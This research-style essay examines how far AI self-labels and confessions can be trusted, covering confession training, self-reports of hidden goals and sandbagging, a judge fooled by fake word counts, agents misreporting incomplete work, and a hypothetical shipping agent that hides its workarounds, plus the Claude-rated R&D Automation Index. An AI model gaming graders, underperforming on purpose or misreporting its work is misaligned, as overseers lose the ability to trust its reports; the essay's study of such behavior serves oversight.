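They then train a small add-on that keeps this pattern active while the model answers general questions that don't mention the behavior, such as whether there is anything unusual about its replies. The training also keeps the model describing the behavior instead of acting it out, for example by replying in French.

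With the add-on, the model's reports revealed all seven behaviors. An earlier method, which trains one add-on and applies it to many models, found some of them and missed others. For those it missed, more than 95% of its reports described behavior the model didn't have. The new method roughly halved such false reports overall. The model therefore contained the information and training could bring it out, but a confident self-report could still be wrong. The method requires the model's training data and access to its inner workings, and the researchers tested it on only one model, with 14 billion parameters.

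A simpler approach is to train a model to admit mistakes. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They tested it on longer tasks in which its instructions gave it a goal and told it to keep that goal secret. In one task, it had to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. The original model always denied having a secret goal, so its F1 score was 0, and training raised the score to 0.98.

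The model could read its secret goal in its instructions, so this test measured its willingness to tell the truth more than its self-knowledge. It also admitted having the goal whether or not it had achieved it. That would be a problem in the shipping audit, where an agent that only considered a workaround belongs in a different category from one that tried it. The model made fewer admissions when asked about harm than when asked about hidden goals, partly because some of the goals weren't clearly harmful. The researchers also suspect that models avoid describing themselves with words like "harmful". Auditors may get more accurate labels if the category names describe an action rather than condemn it.

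OpenAI's confession training comes closest to self-labeling. Joglekar and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes later results. After the model finishes a task, it receives a new instruction to write a report. In the report, the model lists what a good answer should have done, states whether its answer did each of those things, and notes any doubts or conflicts.

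The researchers defined a kind of bad behavior for each evaluation and had another model sort the confessions into five categories. These were admitting that the behavior had broken a requirement, mentioning the behavior without admitting the violation, expressing uncertainty about it, leaving it out, and denying it. Training made a full admission much more likely when the bad behavior had occurred. It changed little otherwise, because even the untrained model rarely confessed to things it hadn't done.

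Results got worse on one evaluation, which tested whether a model deliberately does badly on an exam to avoid a rule against releasing high-scoring models. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that the rule was the reason. The wrong answers were visible, but only the model could supply the reason for them.

Barak and colleagues also report that models are more likely to omit something from a confession when they were confused than when they misbehaved on purpose. If the shipping agent mistakenly treats every page that loads as one it is allowed to use, it won't report a violation. Training for honesty wouldn't fix the resulting labels, but a clearer codebook might.

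Barak and colleagues suggest that having the same model write the confession may help, because it still has access to its internal processing from the task. They haven't yet tested whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own work than about another model's.

### What rewards and penalties do to honest labels

Labels that are honest today may not stay honest if they affect what the model is rewarded for. Suppose the shipping agent gets 1 point in training for delivering the table and loses half a point if it labels the episode a workaround. Auditors check a share q of the episodes, always spot a false label, and take away the whole point when they find one. After a workaround, the agent can expect:

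honest label: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points

false label: 1 − q points

The false label scores higher than the honest one unless the auditors check more than half of all episodes. If they stop deducting points for the honest label, it gets the full point, and a false label scores less however few episodes they check.

Hochberg reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of training. A penalty for detected cheating favors concealed cheating if hiding it lowers the chance of detection enough to outweigh the disadvantages of hiding it. The number of detected cases can then fall while the cheating continues. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of real systems, but OpenAI cites the same risk as its reason for not changing rewards when its misalignment monitors flag a training episode. Hochberg finds that rewarding a model for honestly reporting that it can't do a task can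 help. The developer may need to check some of those reports, because otherwise the model could get the reward for tasks it could have done.

Rewarding an agent for admissions has the same weakness, since it could get the reward by labeling everything a workaround. The reward has to depend on whether the label is right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains why this can lead to honesty even though developers usually can't see what a model believes. A football referee who is rewarded for every call that a perfect video review confirms does best by making the call he thinks is most likely correct. Occasional random mistakes by the reviewer needn't change that. But if the shipping auditors always treat an open page as permitted, the agent does best by repeating their mistake, even if it knows the label is wrong.

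Models can also respond to what they believe a grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained models to believe either that the grader rewards finished tasks while the company's leaders want honesty, or the reverse. A version from late in training was much more willing to lie when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promises only 9% of the time. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model had to report falsified numbers to succeed. Honest labels in a test that obviously grades honesty are therefore weak evidence about labels in ordinary work.

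Rewarding honesty on some tasks may not make a model honest on others. Smyth and colleagues write that OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave a misleading account of 94% of the file reviews they had left incomplete.

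Confession training tries to separate the reward for the answer from the reward for the confession, which depends only on honesty. A model that cheats and admits it keeps whatever reward it earned by cheating. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is also the easier way to earn the confession reward. Even if a lie would fool the judge half of the time, an honest confession earns more on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half of the time. And checking one fault that the model has pointed out is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

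One test used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. The judge got worse at spotting failures in the answers as training went on. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

That is encouraging, although a miscounted sentence is easy to admit and check. An admission that no permission covered a route would be harder to verify. The separation is also incomplete, because the same model produces both outputs, and if one reward teaches it to oversell, that habit could spread to the other output. Barak and colleagues also note that a confession may cover only what the model is asked to report. If nobody asked about scripts that keep running after the agent stops, an honest confession might leave out the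 one that downloaded the table that night.

A developer can also bring the penalty back without changing either reward. Suppose it trains ten versions of the shipping agent and releases the one that labels the fewest of its episodes as workarounds. That version may work around restrictions less often than the others, or it may just label fewer of its workarounds correctly. Hochberg treats choosing which version to release as a form of selection too, so choosing by self-labels favors versions with low counts for either reason.

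## A real case: Claude rating Claude's share of Anthropic's research

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, based on ratings that Claude assigned. The estimate, called the R&D Automation Index, appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on agent oversight and computing power use. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company described its methods in detail so that other labs could use them.

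The shipping agent had an obvious reason to make itself look good, because its labels concerned misconduct. It's less clear whether bias would raise or lower Claude's rating of its share of the research. A high rating credits Claude with more work, but it also supports warnings that AI development is moving too fast.

### How Claude produces the ratings

Anthropic sampled weeks of its employees' work from July 2026 and got about 15,000 tasks, which Claude arranged in a tree of 542 nodes. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the tasks came from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and 378 of the nodes are at the finest level of detail.

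A Claude agent then gathers evidence on how people do each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude judge uses that evidence to assign a level from AL0 to AL5. The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI, where Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed a way to track the automation of AI research. (O\*NET is a US government database of occupations and their tasks.) At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3 it "collaborates", at AL4 it "leads", and at AL5 it works with no human involvement. IT之家 says that at AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level request while a person only supervises.

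The judge put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February. It put none at AL5 and more than 90% at AL3 or above, according to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

This is fresh-copy labeling because the judge rates work done in a separate conversation. Self-attribution bias should therefore be small, but Anthropic warns that the judge could make the same errors as the model it checks.

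Claude also arranged the tasks and gathered the evidence, so it could introduce mistakes before the judge sees anything. Some of the evidence may come from reports Claude wrote at the end of its own sessions, and agents' reports often contain false claims. A judge that trusted a false claim could apply the scale correctly and still give the wrong level.

### What the human comparison adds

Anthropic had employees rate tasks without seeing the judge's levels. The judge's levels matched the employees' 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Pairs of employees chose the same level 35% of the time.

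This is a better check than many published self-labels get. The employees couldn't copy the judge's answer, and comparing employees with each other shows how hard the task is for people. Anthropic also froze the task list, so changes to the list can't explain the index's rise from February to August.

The employees are a natural choice because they know the work, but they aren't outsiders, and their ratings may not be a good standard. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, criticized an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse answer options (METR, 2026). It added that its own research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. That was a different survey, but the 35% agreement between employees suggests that rating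 automation is difficult too.

It is tempting to compare 59% with 35% and conclude that Claude rates tasks more reliably than people do. However, the two figures are hard to reconcile. Suppose that, for a typical task, 59% of employees would choose the judge's level, 38% would be one level away and 3% would be further off. If the near misses were split evenly above and below, two randomly chosen employees would agree about this often:

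0.59² + 2 × 0.19² = 0.42

Any other split, or differences between tasks, would raise the figure. The employees agreed only 35% of the time. If few pairs of employees rated the same tasks, the gap could be due to chance. The pairs may also have rated harder tasks, or Anthropic may have compared the judge with a combined rating from several employees, which would contain fewer errors than one person's. In the last two cases, the 59% and the 35% don't measure the same thing.

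The precision of both figures depends on how many ratings they are based on. An agreement rate of 59% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 50 independent ratings, and about 4 points with 500.

### How much agreement chance would produce

Most of the work falls into two levels, so two raters would often agree even if they never looked at the tasks. The published shares imply that about 26% of the work is at AL4, 64% at AL3 and up to 10% lower down. As an illustration, suppose that the lower 10% is all at AL2 and that the judge and the employees both use the three levels at these rates, but independently of each other:

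exact agreement by chance = 0.26² + 0.64² + 0.10² = 0.49

agreement within one level by chance = 1 − 2 × 0.26 × 0.10 = 0.95

The reported 97% is then hardly better than chance. The 59% is 10 points above chance, which gives a kappa of (0.59 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.20.

This is not an estimate of the real kappa, because the published figures are shares of work, and the tasks that employees rated may have been distributed differently. The employees also can't have used the levels in quite these proportions, because they would then have agreed with each other about 49% of the time by chance, and they agreed only 35% of the time. Their ratings were probably more spread out.

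Suppose instead that employees put 5% of tasks at AL1, 20% at AL2, 45% at AL3, 25% at AL4 and 5% at AL5, while the judge's levels stay the same. The table compares the two assumptions. The last column shows kappa with linear weights, which gives partial credit for near misses. This calculation assumes that the 3% of ratings more than one level apart were exactly two levels apart.

| Employees' ratings | Exact agreement by chance | Within one level by chance | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
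|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the judge's | 49% | 95% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| More spread out | 37% | 84% | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The same validation result can therefore look poor or moderate, depending on the distribution of ratings, which can't be determined from the three agreement percentages. Whatever the distribution, kappa for the exact levels can't exceed the observed agreement of 0.59. This is below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, though weighted kappa could be higher.

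The second row also shows why beating the employees' 35% isn't enough. A program that answered AL3 for every task, without reading any evidence, would match those employees 45% of the time and be within one level 90% of the time, while reporting that Claude leads none of the work.

The real judge distinguished August from February. If the same judge rated both months, it doesn't assign AL4 indiscriminately, because it put less than 1% of February's work at that level. So I'm fairly confident that Claude's role grew, but much less confident that 26% is the right figure for August.

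### The line between AL3 and AL4

The 26% depends only on the boundary between AL3 and AL4, so one-level disagreements there can change the result. Suppose the judge rates 100 tasks of equal size and puts 26 at AL4, 64 at AL3 and 10 at AL2. Employees might put 16 of those 26 at AL3 and agree on the other ten, which would make their AL4 figure 10%. Or they might agree on all 26 and move another 16 from AL3 to AL4, which would make it 42%. In both cases, the other disagreements can fall lower on the scale so that exact agreement is 59% and agreement within one level is 97%.

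A full table of the judge's levels against the employees' levels would distinguish these cases. Agreement within one level is a reasonable check on an average level, but it counts the most important mistake for this index as agreement.

The boundary can also exaggerate change. Suppose the judge switches from AL3 to AL4 when Claude's contribution to a task reaches 50%, and Claude's contribution to a quarter of all tasks rises from 45% to 55% from one month to the next. The share of work that Claude "leads" then rises from 0% to 25%, although its contribution to those tasks grew by only 10 percentage points. The real scale has no numerical cutoff, but any threshold can have this effect when many tasks are close to it.

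Forecasters already extrapolate from the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If many similar tasks crossed the line together in the summer of 2026, the remaining tasks may take longer to follow. But they could cross sooner if most of them are now just below the line. The average level, or the number of tasks the judge found borderline, would help show which is more likely.

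### What "leads" measures

Even a judge that agreed perfectly with employees might not measure what readers take "leads" to mean. IT之家 describes AL4 as carrying out a task under supervision. Wheatley describes the move from collaborating to leading as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take research. Suppose a researcher decides which experiment to run, and Claude writes the code, runs it and drafts the analysis. Claude leads by IT之家's description but not by Wheatley's. Readers worried about people losing control of research would care more about Wheatley's.

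A node covers a type of task, and the work within it may vary. If Claude handles seven out of ten crashed training runs almost alone and people handle the other three, a single level for "investigate crashed runs" can't describe both. The 26% is therefore the share of work in categories that the judge placed at AL4, not the share of work that Claude did.

Freezing the task list keeps the comparison consistent, but the list only covers work that existed in July. Work that was common in February but gone by July would be missing, so the index would not capture the change if Claude had automated that work. Sampling human employees' weeks could also undercount the most automated work, because a job that runs without anyone's attention may barely appear in a person's week. The zero at AL5 may therefore be partly a result of how Anthropic sampled the work.

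Other evidence suggests that AI can't yet do research entirely alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents tried to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's performance gains, even with thousands of dollars of computing time. This was one project, much harder than a typical task on a staff member's list, so it supports the zero at AL5 but can't test the 26% at AL4. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is another reason to check the index against records that Claude didn't write.

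### What METR's assessment adds

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

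This evidence, some of which doesn't depend on a Claude judge, supports the idea that AI does a substantial part of the work. But a change in pace can't confirm what share of the work AI does. If everything at AL4 took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, the remaining work would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. Many other combinations would double it too, including some with far less work at AL4.

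Outsiders also can't recheck most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A dispute over one of Anthropic's own estimates shows how much information a cutoff can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from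 one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

In a separate review of that report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Similarly, a task just below AL4 can be almost the same as one just above it.

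### The test that would add most

The most useful next step would be for coders outside Anthropic to label a random sample of individual tasks from February and August, using the original records instead of evidence that Claude selected. They would decide whether each task meets the definition of AL4 without seeing the level the judge assigned. The evaluators would shuffle the two months together and remove dates and model names where possible, to keep the coders from letting an expectation of more automation in August influence their labels.

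This would test the boundary that produces the headline figure and catch mistakes in the evidence Claude gathered. With 200 tasks from each month, drawn in proportion to their share of the work, a result near 26% for August would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If the outside coders found 12% for August, the judge would be overstating Claude's role. If they found 25% for August but 10% for February, the judge's August figure would look sound, but the rise it reported between those months would look too steep.

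The evaluators could check some answers against automatic logs, as Anthropic did when it compared labels for coding sessions with records of changed lines. For the index, useful records would include how often a person redirected the agent, rewrote its work or took over. These could help identify tasks labeled AL4 in which people had intervened constantly, though they wouldn't show conclusively who made the important decisions.

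It would be cheaper to have another company's model repeat the judge's work. Park's list of what outside verification of the index needs includes a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. A second model could rate every task, but it might make many of the same mistakes. If it worked from the evidence Claude had gathered, it couldn't detect what Claude had left out. Running the same Claude judge again would test only whether its ratings are stable.

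Some measures don't need a rater. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking, among other things, the capital share of spending on AI research, the part that goes to things like computing power instead of staff. They also want third parties to track such measures. The capital share could rise for reasons other than automation, such as higher chip prices, but an auditor can calculate it from accounts.

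Outsiders may soon be able to run the blind test. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, partly to monitor measures like this one. These evaluators could label confidential tasks inside the company and publish only a table comparing their labels with the judge's.

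## Correcting the counts and deciding what the labels may be used for

Auditors can also use a table that compares a model's labels with human labels to correct later counts. The shipping agent reports too few workarounds, but if it misses about the same share every month, the auditors can estimate the true number from its count.

### Working backward from the labeled rate

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It needs the agent's recall and its specificity, the share of ordinary episodes that the agent correctly leaves out of the workaround category. In the 200-episode audit, recall was 6/18, or 33.3%, and specificity was 180/182, or 98.9%. The agent's workaround labels are a mixture of workarounds it caught and ordinary episodes it flagged by mistake:

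labeled rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (labeled rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose that in a later month the agent labels 250 of 10,000 episodes, or 2.5%, as workarounds:

true rate = (0.025 + 0.989 − 1) / (0.333 + 0.989 − 1) = 0.014 / 0.322 = 4.3%

In the month of the audit, the agent labeled 4% of episodes as workarounds and the humans found 9%. Between the two months, the labeled rate fell by 38% and the corrected rate fell by 52%. The raw labels understate the improvement because false alarms make up about one percentage point of the labeled rate in both months and don't decrease when the agent behaves better.

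Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge's raw count is too high when true cases are rare enough and too low when they are more common. For the shipping agent, false alarms and misses cancel out when 1.6% of episodes are workarounds. Below that rate, false alarms would outnumber misses. An agent that underreports workarounds today could therefore overreport them after its behavior improves, even if it labels episodes the same way.

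### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The correction divides by 0.322, so it roughly triples any error in the labeled rate. That divisor, recall + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels unrelated to the truth.

The audit had only 18 true workarounds, so recall could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 56%. The corrected rate is about 9% if recall is 16%, the same as in the month of the audit, and about 2.5% if recall is 56%, in which case the raw count would have been correct by chance.

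The false-alarm rate matters even more because it applies to nearly every episode. The audit found two false alarms among 182 ordinary episodes, which is compatible with a true rate between 0.3% and 3.9%. If the rate were 2.5%, false alarms alone could account for all 250 labels, and the corrected rate would be zero. Lee and colleagues' formula, which combines the uncertainty in recall, specificity and the labeled rate, gives a 95% interval of 0% to about 8.5% for the corrected rate in the later month.

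The earlier sample of 360 episodes is more useful here. It included 200 flagged episodes, enough for a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate, which was about 1.1%. Recall was estimated at between 22% and 48%. With those figures, the corrected rate is roughly 3% to 7%.

Human labels can give a more precise estimate on their own than when used to correct a model's counts. If the coders labeled 200 new episodes from the later month, those labels alone would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, compared with more than 5 for the correction based on the 200 old ones. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for the same number of human labels. By their formula, when true cases make up half of the total, a judge with equal recall and specificity needs about 85% on both before the correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena,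 where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

A bigger problem is that recall may have changed since the audit. Suppose workarounds still make up 9% of episodes in the later month, but the agent now catches only one in six of them instead of one in three:

labeled rate = 0.167 × 0.09 + 0.011 × 0.91 = 2.5%

If the number of workarounds an agent reports falls by half, the agent may be working around half as many restrictions, or it may be reporting half as many of its workarounds. No formula can distinguish the two using only the agent's labels and an old audit. A model update could cause either change, and so could training that penalizes the agent for admitting violations. The auditors need new human labels to find out which change occurred.

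### Adding a fresh human sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine a large number of machine labels with a small number of trusted ones. The machine labels every unit, and people label a random sample of the same material. The sample shows how far off the machine's rate is, and the analyst adjusts the overall rate by that amount:

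corrected rate = machine's rate overall − (machine's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose the shipping auditors draw 400 random episodes from the later month. The human coders find 30 workarounds (7.5%). The agent had labeled 12 of the 400 as workarounds (3%), of which seven were right and five were false alarms. The agent's rate in the sample is therefore 4.5 points too low. Adding 4.5 points to its 2.5% rate for the whole month gives a corrected rate of 7.0%.

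| Method | Estimated rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's 10,000 labels, uncorrected | 2.5% | ±0.3 points |
| Correction with the old recall and specificity | 4.3% | more than ±5 points |
| 400 new human labels alone | 7.5% | ±2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7.0% | ±2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with tuning | 7.2% | ±2.4 points |

The uncorrected rate is probably the furthest from the truth, even though it looks the most precise. Its margin of error accounts for the choice of episodes but not for the agent's labeling mistakes.

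Prediction-powered inference is valid however bad the machine labels are, but bad labels don't make the estimate more precise. The original method can even do worse than human labels alone, and *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the machine labels get. In the shipping example, the best weight is about one half, which makes the agent's 10,000 labels and the 400 human labels together about as informative as 450 human labels. If an outside model had instead found 27 of the 30 workarounds and raised four false alarms, the margin would be 1.4 points, which would otherwise take nearly 1,400 human labels. An accurate outside model can therefore save much more human work than this agent's self-labels do.

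*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for yes-or-no labels in large samples, the tuned method is equivalent to finding the share of true cases among flagged and unflagged units separately, then weighting each group by its size. The auditors have already done this calculation. The paper also proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan and Gladen correction unless the labels are perfect. When a tenth of the human votes from Chatbot Arena were used to correct two judge models, the tuned method gave intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan and Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly useless for estimating a win rate.

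Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the older Rogan and Gladen correction, because prediction-powered inference gives wrong estimates if true cases are more or less common in the human-labeled sample than in the material under study. The older correction tolerates that difference, provided that recall and specificity are the same in both. The two papers assume different situations. Auditors who can label a random sample from the current month should use prediction-powered inference, which remains valid even if recall has changed. The Rogan and Gladen correction is for months without human labels, and it depends on the assumption that the agent still labels the same way.

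Auditors may also want to train a small classifier on their human labels and use its labels in place of the agent's. Testing the classifier on the human labels it was trained on would make its errors look too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a method that uses the same small set of human labels for both training and correction, which gives more precise results than setting aside part of the set for training.

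### When errors depend on what the auditors are studying

Besides the overall rate, the auditors may want to know whether the agent works around restrictions more often when a user sets a deadline. Suppose it does so in 5% of episodes without a deadline and 10% of episodes with one, but correctly labels 60% of its workarounds without a deadline and only 30% with one. If there are no false alarms, it labels 3% of episodes as workarounds in both groups, so the deadline appears to make no difference.

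High accuracy doesn't prevent this. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated a study that used 90%-accurate labels to estimate how a category relates to other variables. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 40% of the time.

Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, gives each unit an adjusted value that the analyst uses instead of the label. In its simplest form:

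adjusted value = machine label + (human label − machine label) / probability of being sampled

The second term applies only to units that people checked. In the shipping audit, each episode had a 4% chance (400 in 10,000) of being sampled, so the auditors divide by 0.04. A workaround that the agent missed gets a value of 25, because it stands for 25 episodes like it, and a false alarm gets 1 − 25, or −24. Every other episode keeps the agent's label, 1 or 0. The values add up to 700, which is again 7.0% of 10,000. The auditors can also average the values separately for episodes with and without deadlines, or use them in a regression.

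The full method replaces the machine label with a prediction based on that label and other information about the unit, such as the type of website. The analyst trains the prediction model on one part of the human-labeled data and applies it to another.

Egami and colleagues' guarantee holds even if the labels are badly biased, but the auditors must know each episode's chance of being checked, and that chance must be above zero. They can check a larger share of the episodes labeled "used a permitted alternative", where misses are likely. If they never check episodes labeled "stopped and reported", no correction can recover the workarounds mislabeled that way.

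### How often label errors change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often model labels lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models and several prompts for each task, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported.

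The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. Random conclusions would be wrong about 62% of the time. With GPT-4o's labels, researchers would have found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed. In another 4%, they would have found a significant difference in the opposite direction, compared with about 16% for the smallest models.

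The authors call this "LLM hacking", after "p-hacking", in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. It can happen by accident, since every researcher has to choose a model and a prompt, but it would also be easy to do on purpose. At least one of the tested combinations produced a significant difference in 94% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and at least one reversed the difference in 68% of the cases where the human labels showed a real one. Someone choosing from only the seven best models could still have produced a false difference in about 70% of cases.

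The usual signs of good labels offered limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 96% led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. High agreement among human coders didn't predict fewer wrong conclusions. Passing Calderon and colleagues' test didn't guarantee a correct conclusion, and neither did careful prompting. Conclusions were least reliable when results were close to the cutoff for statistical significance.

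These rates are probably too high for current models. The newest models in the study were of the GPT-4o and Qwen3 generation, and the researchers limited answers to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Part of the error also comes from classifying every result as "significant" or "not significant", because a small change in the labels can then flip the conclusion. Asirvatham and colleagues found that prompt wording made little difference in their own tests, but they still say that researchers need to measure label errors against validation data and correct for them.

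Human labels helped most with avoiding false discoveries. With just 100 of them and no model labels, researchers found a nonexistent difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also reduced false discoveries, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mix did, because corrected estimates have wider intervals when there are few human labels. For the shipping audit, falsely reporting that workarounds have fallen may be worse than failing to detect a fall, so the auditors should accept the wider interval. They should also choose the model and prompt before they see any monthly counts.

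### What to require for each use

These methods correct totals, so they can show that the agent missed several hundred workarounds but not which episodes contained them. Whether self-labels are good enough therefore depends on how they will be used.

| Use | Error that matters most | Statistic to require | Can self-labels suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a trend | Recall or specificity changes between periods | Corrected rate for each period and an interval for the change | Yes, with new human labels in each period |
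| Comparing two models | The labels miss more of one model's cases than the other's | Recall and specificity for each model and an interval for the corrected difference | No |
| Choosing cases for human review | Missed cases | Recall for the number of cases that reviewers can read | Only alongside other ways of finding cases |
| Letting an action proceed | A dangerous action labeled safe | Upper limit on the share of dangerous actions that get through | No, but they can be a reason to stop one |

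A consistent error does little harm when measuring a trend. If an agent always labels a third of its workarounds, its counts will still show whether workarounds are becoming more common. The auditors can't assume the error is consistent, so they need human labels in every period they compare. With 400 human labels per month, they could detect a fall in the true rate from 9% to 4%, but a fall from 9% to 7% would be within the margin of error.

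Comparing models is riskier, because labels may be more accurate for one model than for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from a set of biology questions, where Gemma 3 was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5, but a judge model, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Applying one Rogan and Gladen correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with an interval that excluded zero. A single correction couldn't fit both models because the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

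Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between them. A large difference is a clear warning against a shared correction, but a shared correction can also be unsafe when the difference is small. On math questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

If two agents each label their own episodes, their rates can differ because the agents label differently as well as because they behave differently. An overseer should have the same outside coder label both agents' episodes and correct each agent's rate using a human-labeled sample of that agent's episodes.

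Self-labels are more useful for deciding which episodes people should read. In the month of the first audit, 75% of the episodes the agent flagged were workarounds, compared with about 6% of the rest. A reviewer would find 12 times as many workarounds by reading flagged episodes as by reading the same number of random unflagged ones. But the flagged episodes contained only a third of all workarounds, so reviewers should also read episodes flagged by an outside model or a log check, and a random sample of those that none of the three flagged.

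When a label decides whether an action goes ahead, correcting the average afterward doesn't help someone whose files the agent has already deleted. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using model labels to decide high-stakes matters about individuals, such as hiring or diagnosis, except as advice under strict human oversight. Developers should be similarly cautious about using labels to permit dangerous commands, and should test the labels on dangerous actions specifically. Even if the model catches all 300 dangerous actions in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. Such a test is also weak evidence that the model would catch a dangerous command that an attacker has tried to make look harmless.

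The agent's label can still be used to stop a command, but not to approve one by itself. If the agent rates its own command as dangerous, the program should stop and ask a person. If the agent rates it as safe, some other check should have to agree before the command runs. The agent's leniency toward itself then does no harm, as long as the other check is good enough on its own.

### When to test again

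The measured recall and specificity apply only to the model, prompt and kind of work that were tested. A new model version needs a new test, even if the developer calls the update minor. When a model labels its own behavior, an update changes both the labeler and the behavior. The auditors can check whether the labeling standards have changed by having the new version relabel old episodes in new conversations. They also need human labels for episodes the new version produced, because its workarounds may differ in kind and it may be more lenient toward its own work.

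The labels also need a test whenever the prompt, codebook or log format changes, and before anyone uses them in training or to choose which version to release.

New kinds of task are easier to overlook, because the labeling system hasn't changed. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method for correcting a judge's confidence in its answers, and warns that the method may not protect groups missing from the correction data. Chen and colleagues' results show that a judge can perform very differently on similar tasks. GPT-5.2's J was 0.46 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 when it compared the same Claude model with a Qwen model, although each estimate came from fewer than 50 human votes. If the shipping agent starts booking freight as well as collecting prices, its recall on price tables may not apply to bookings.

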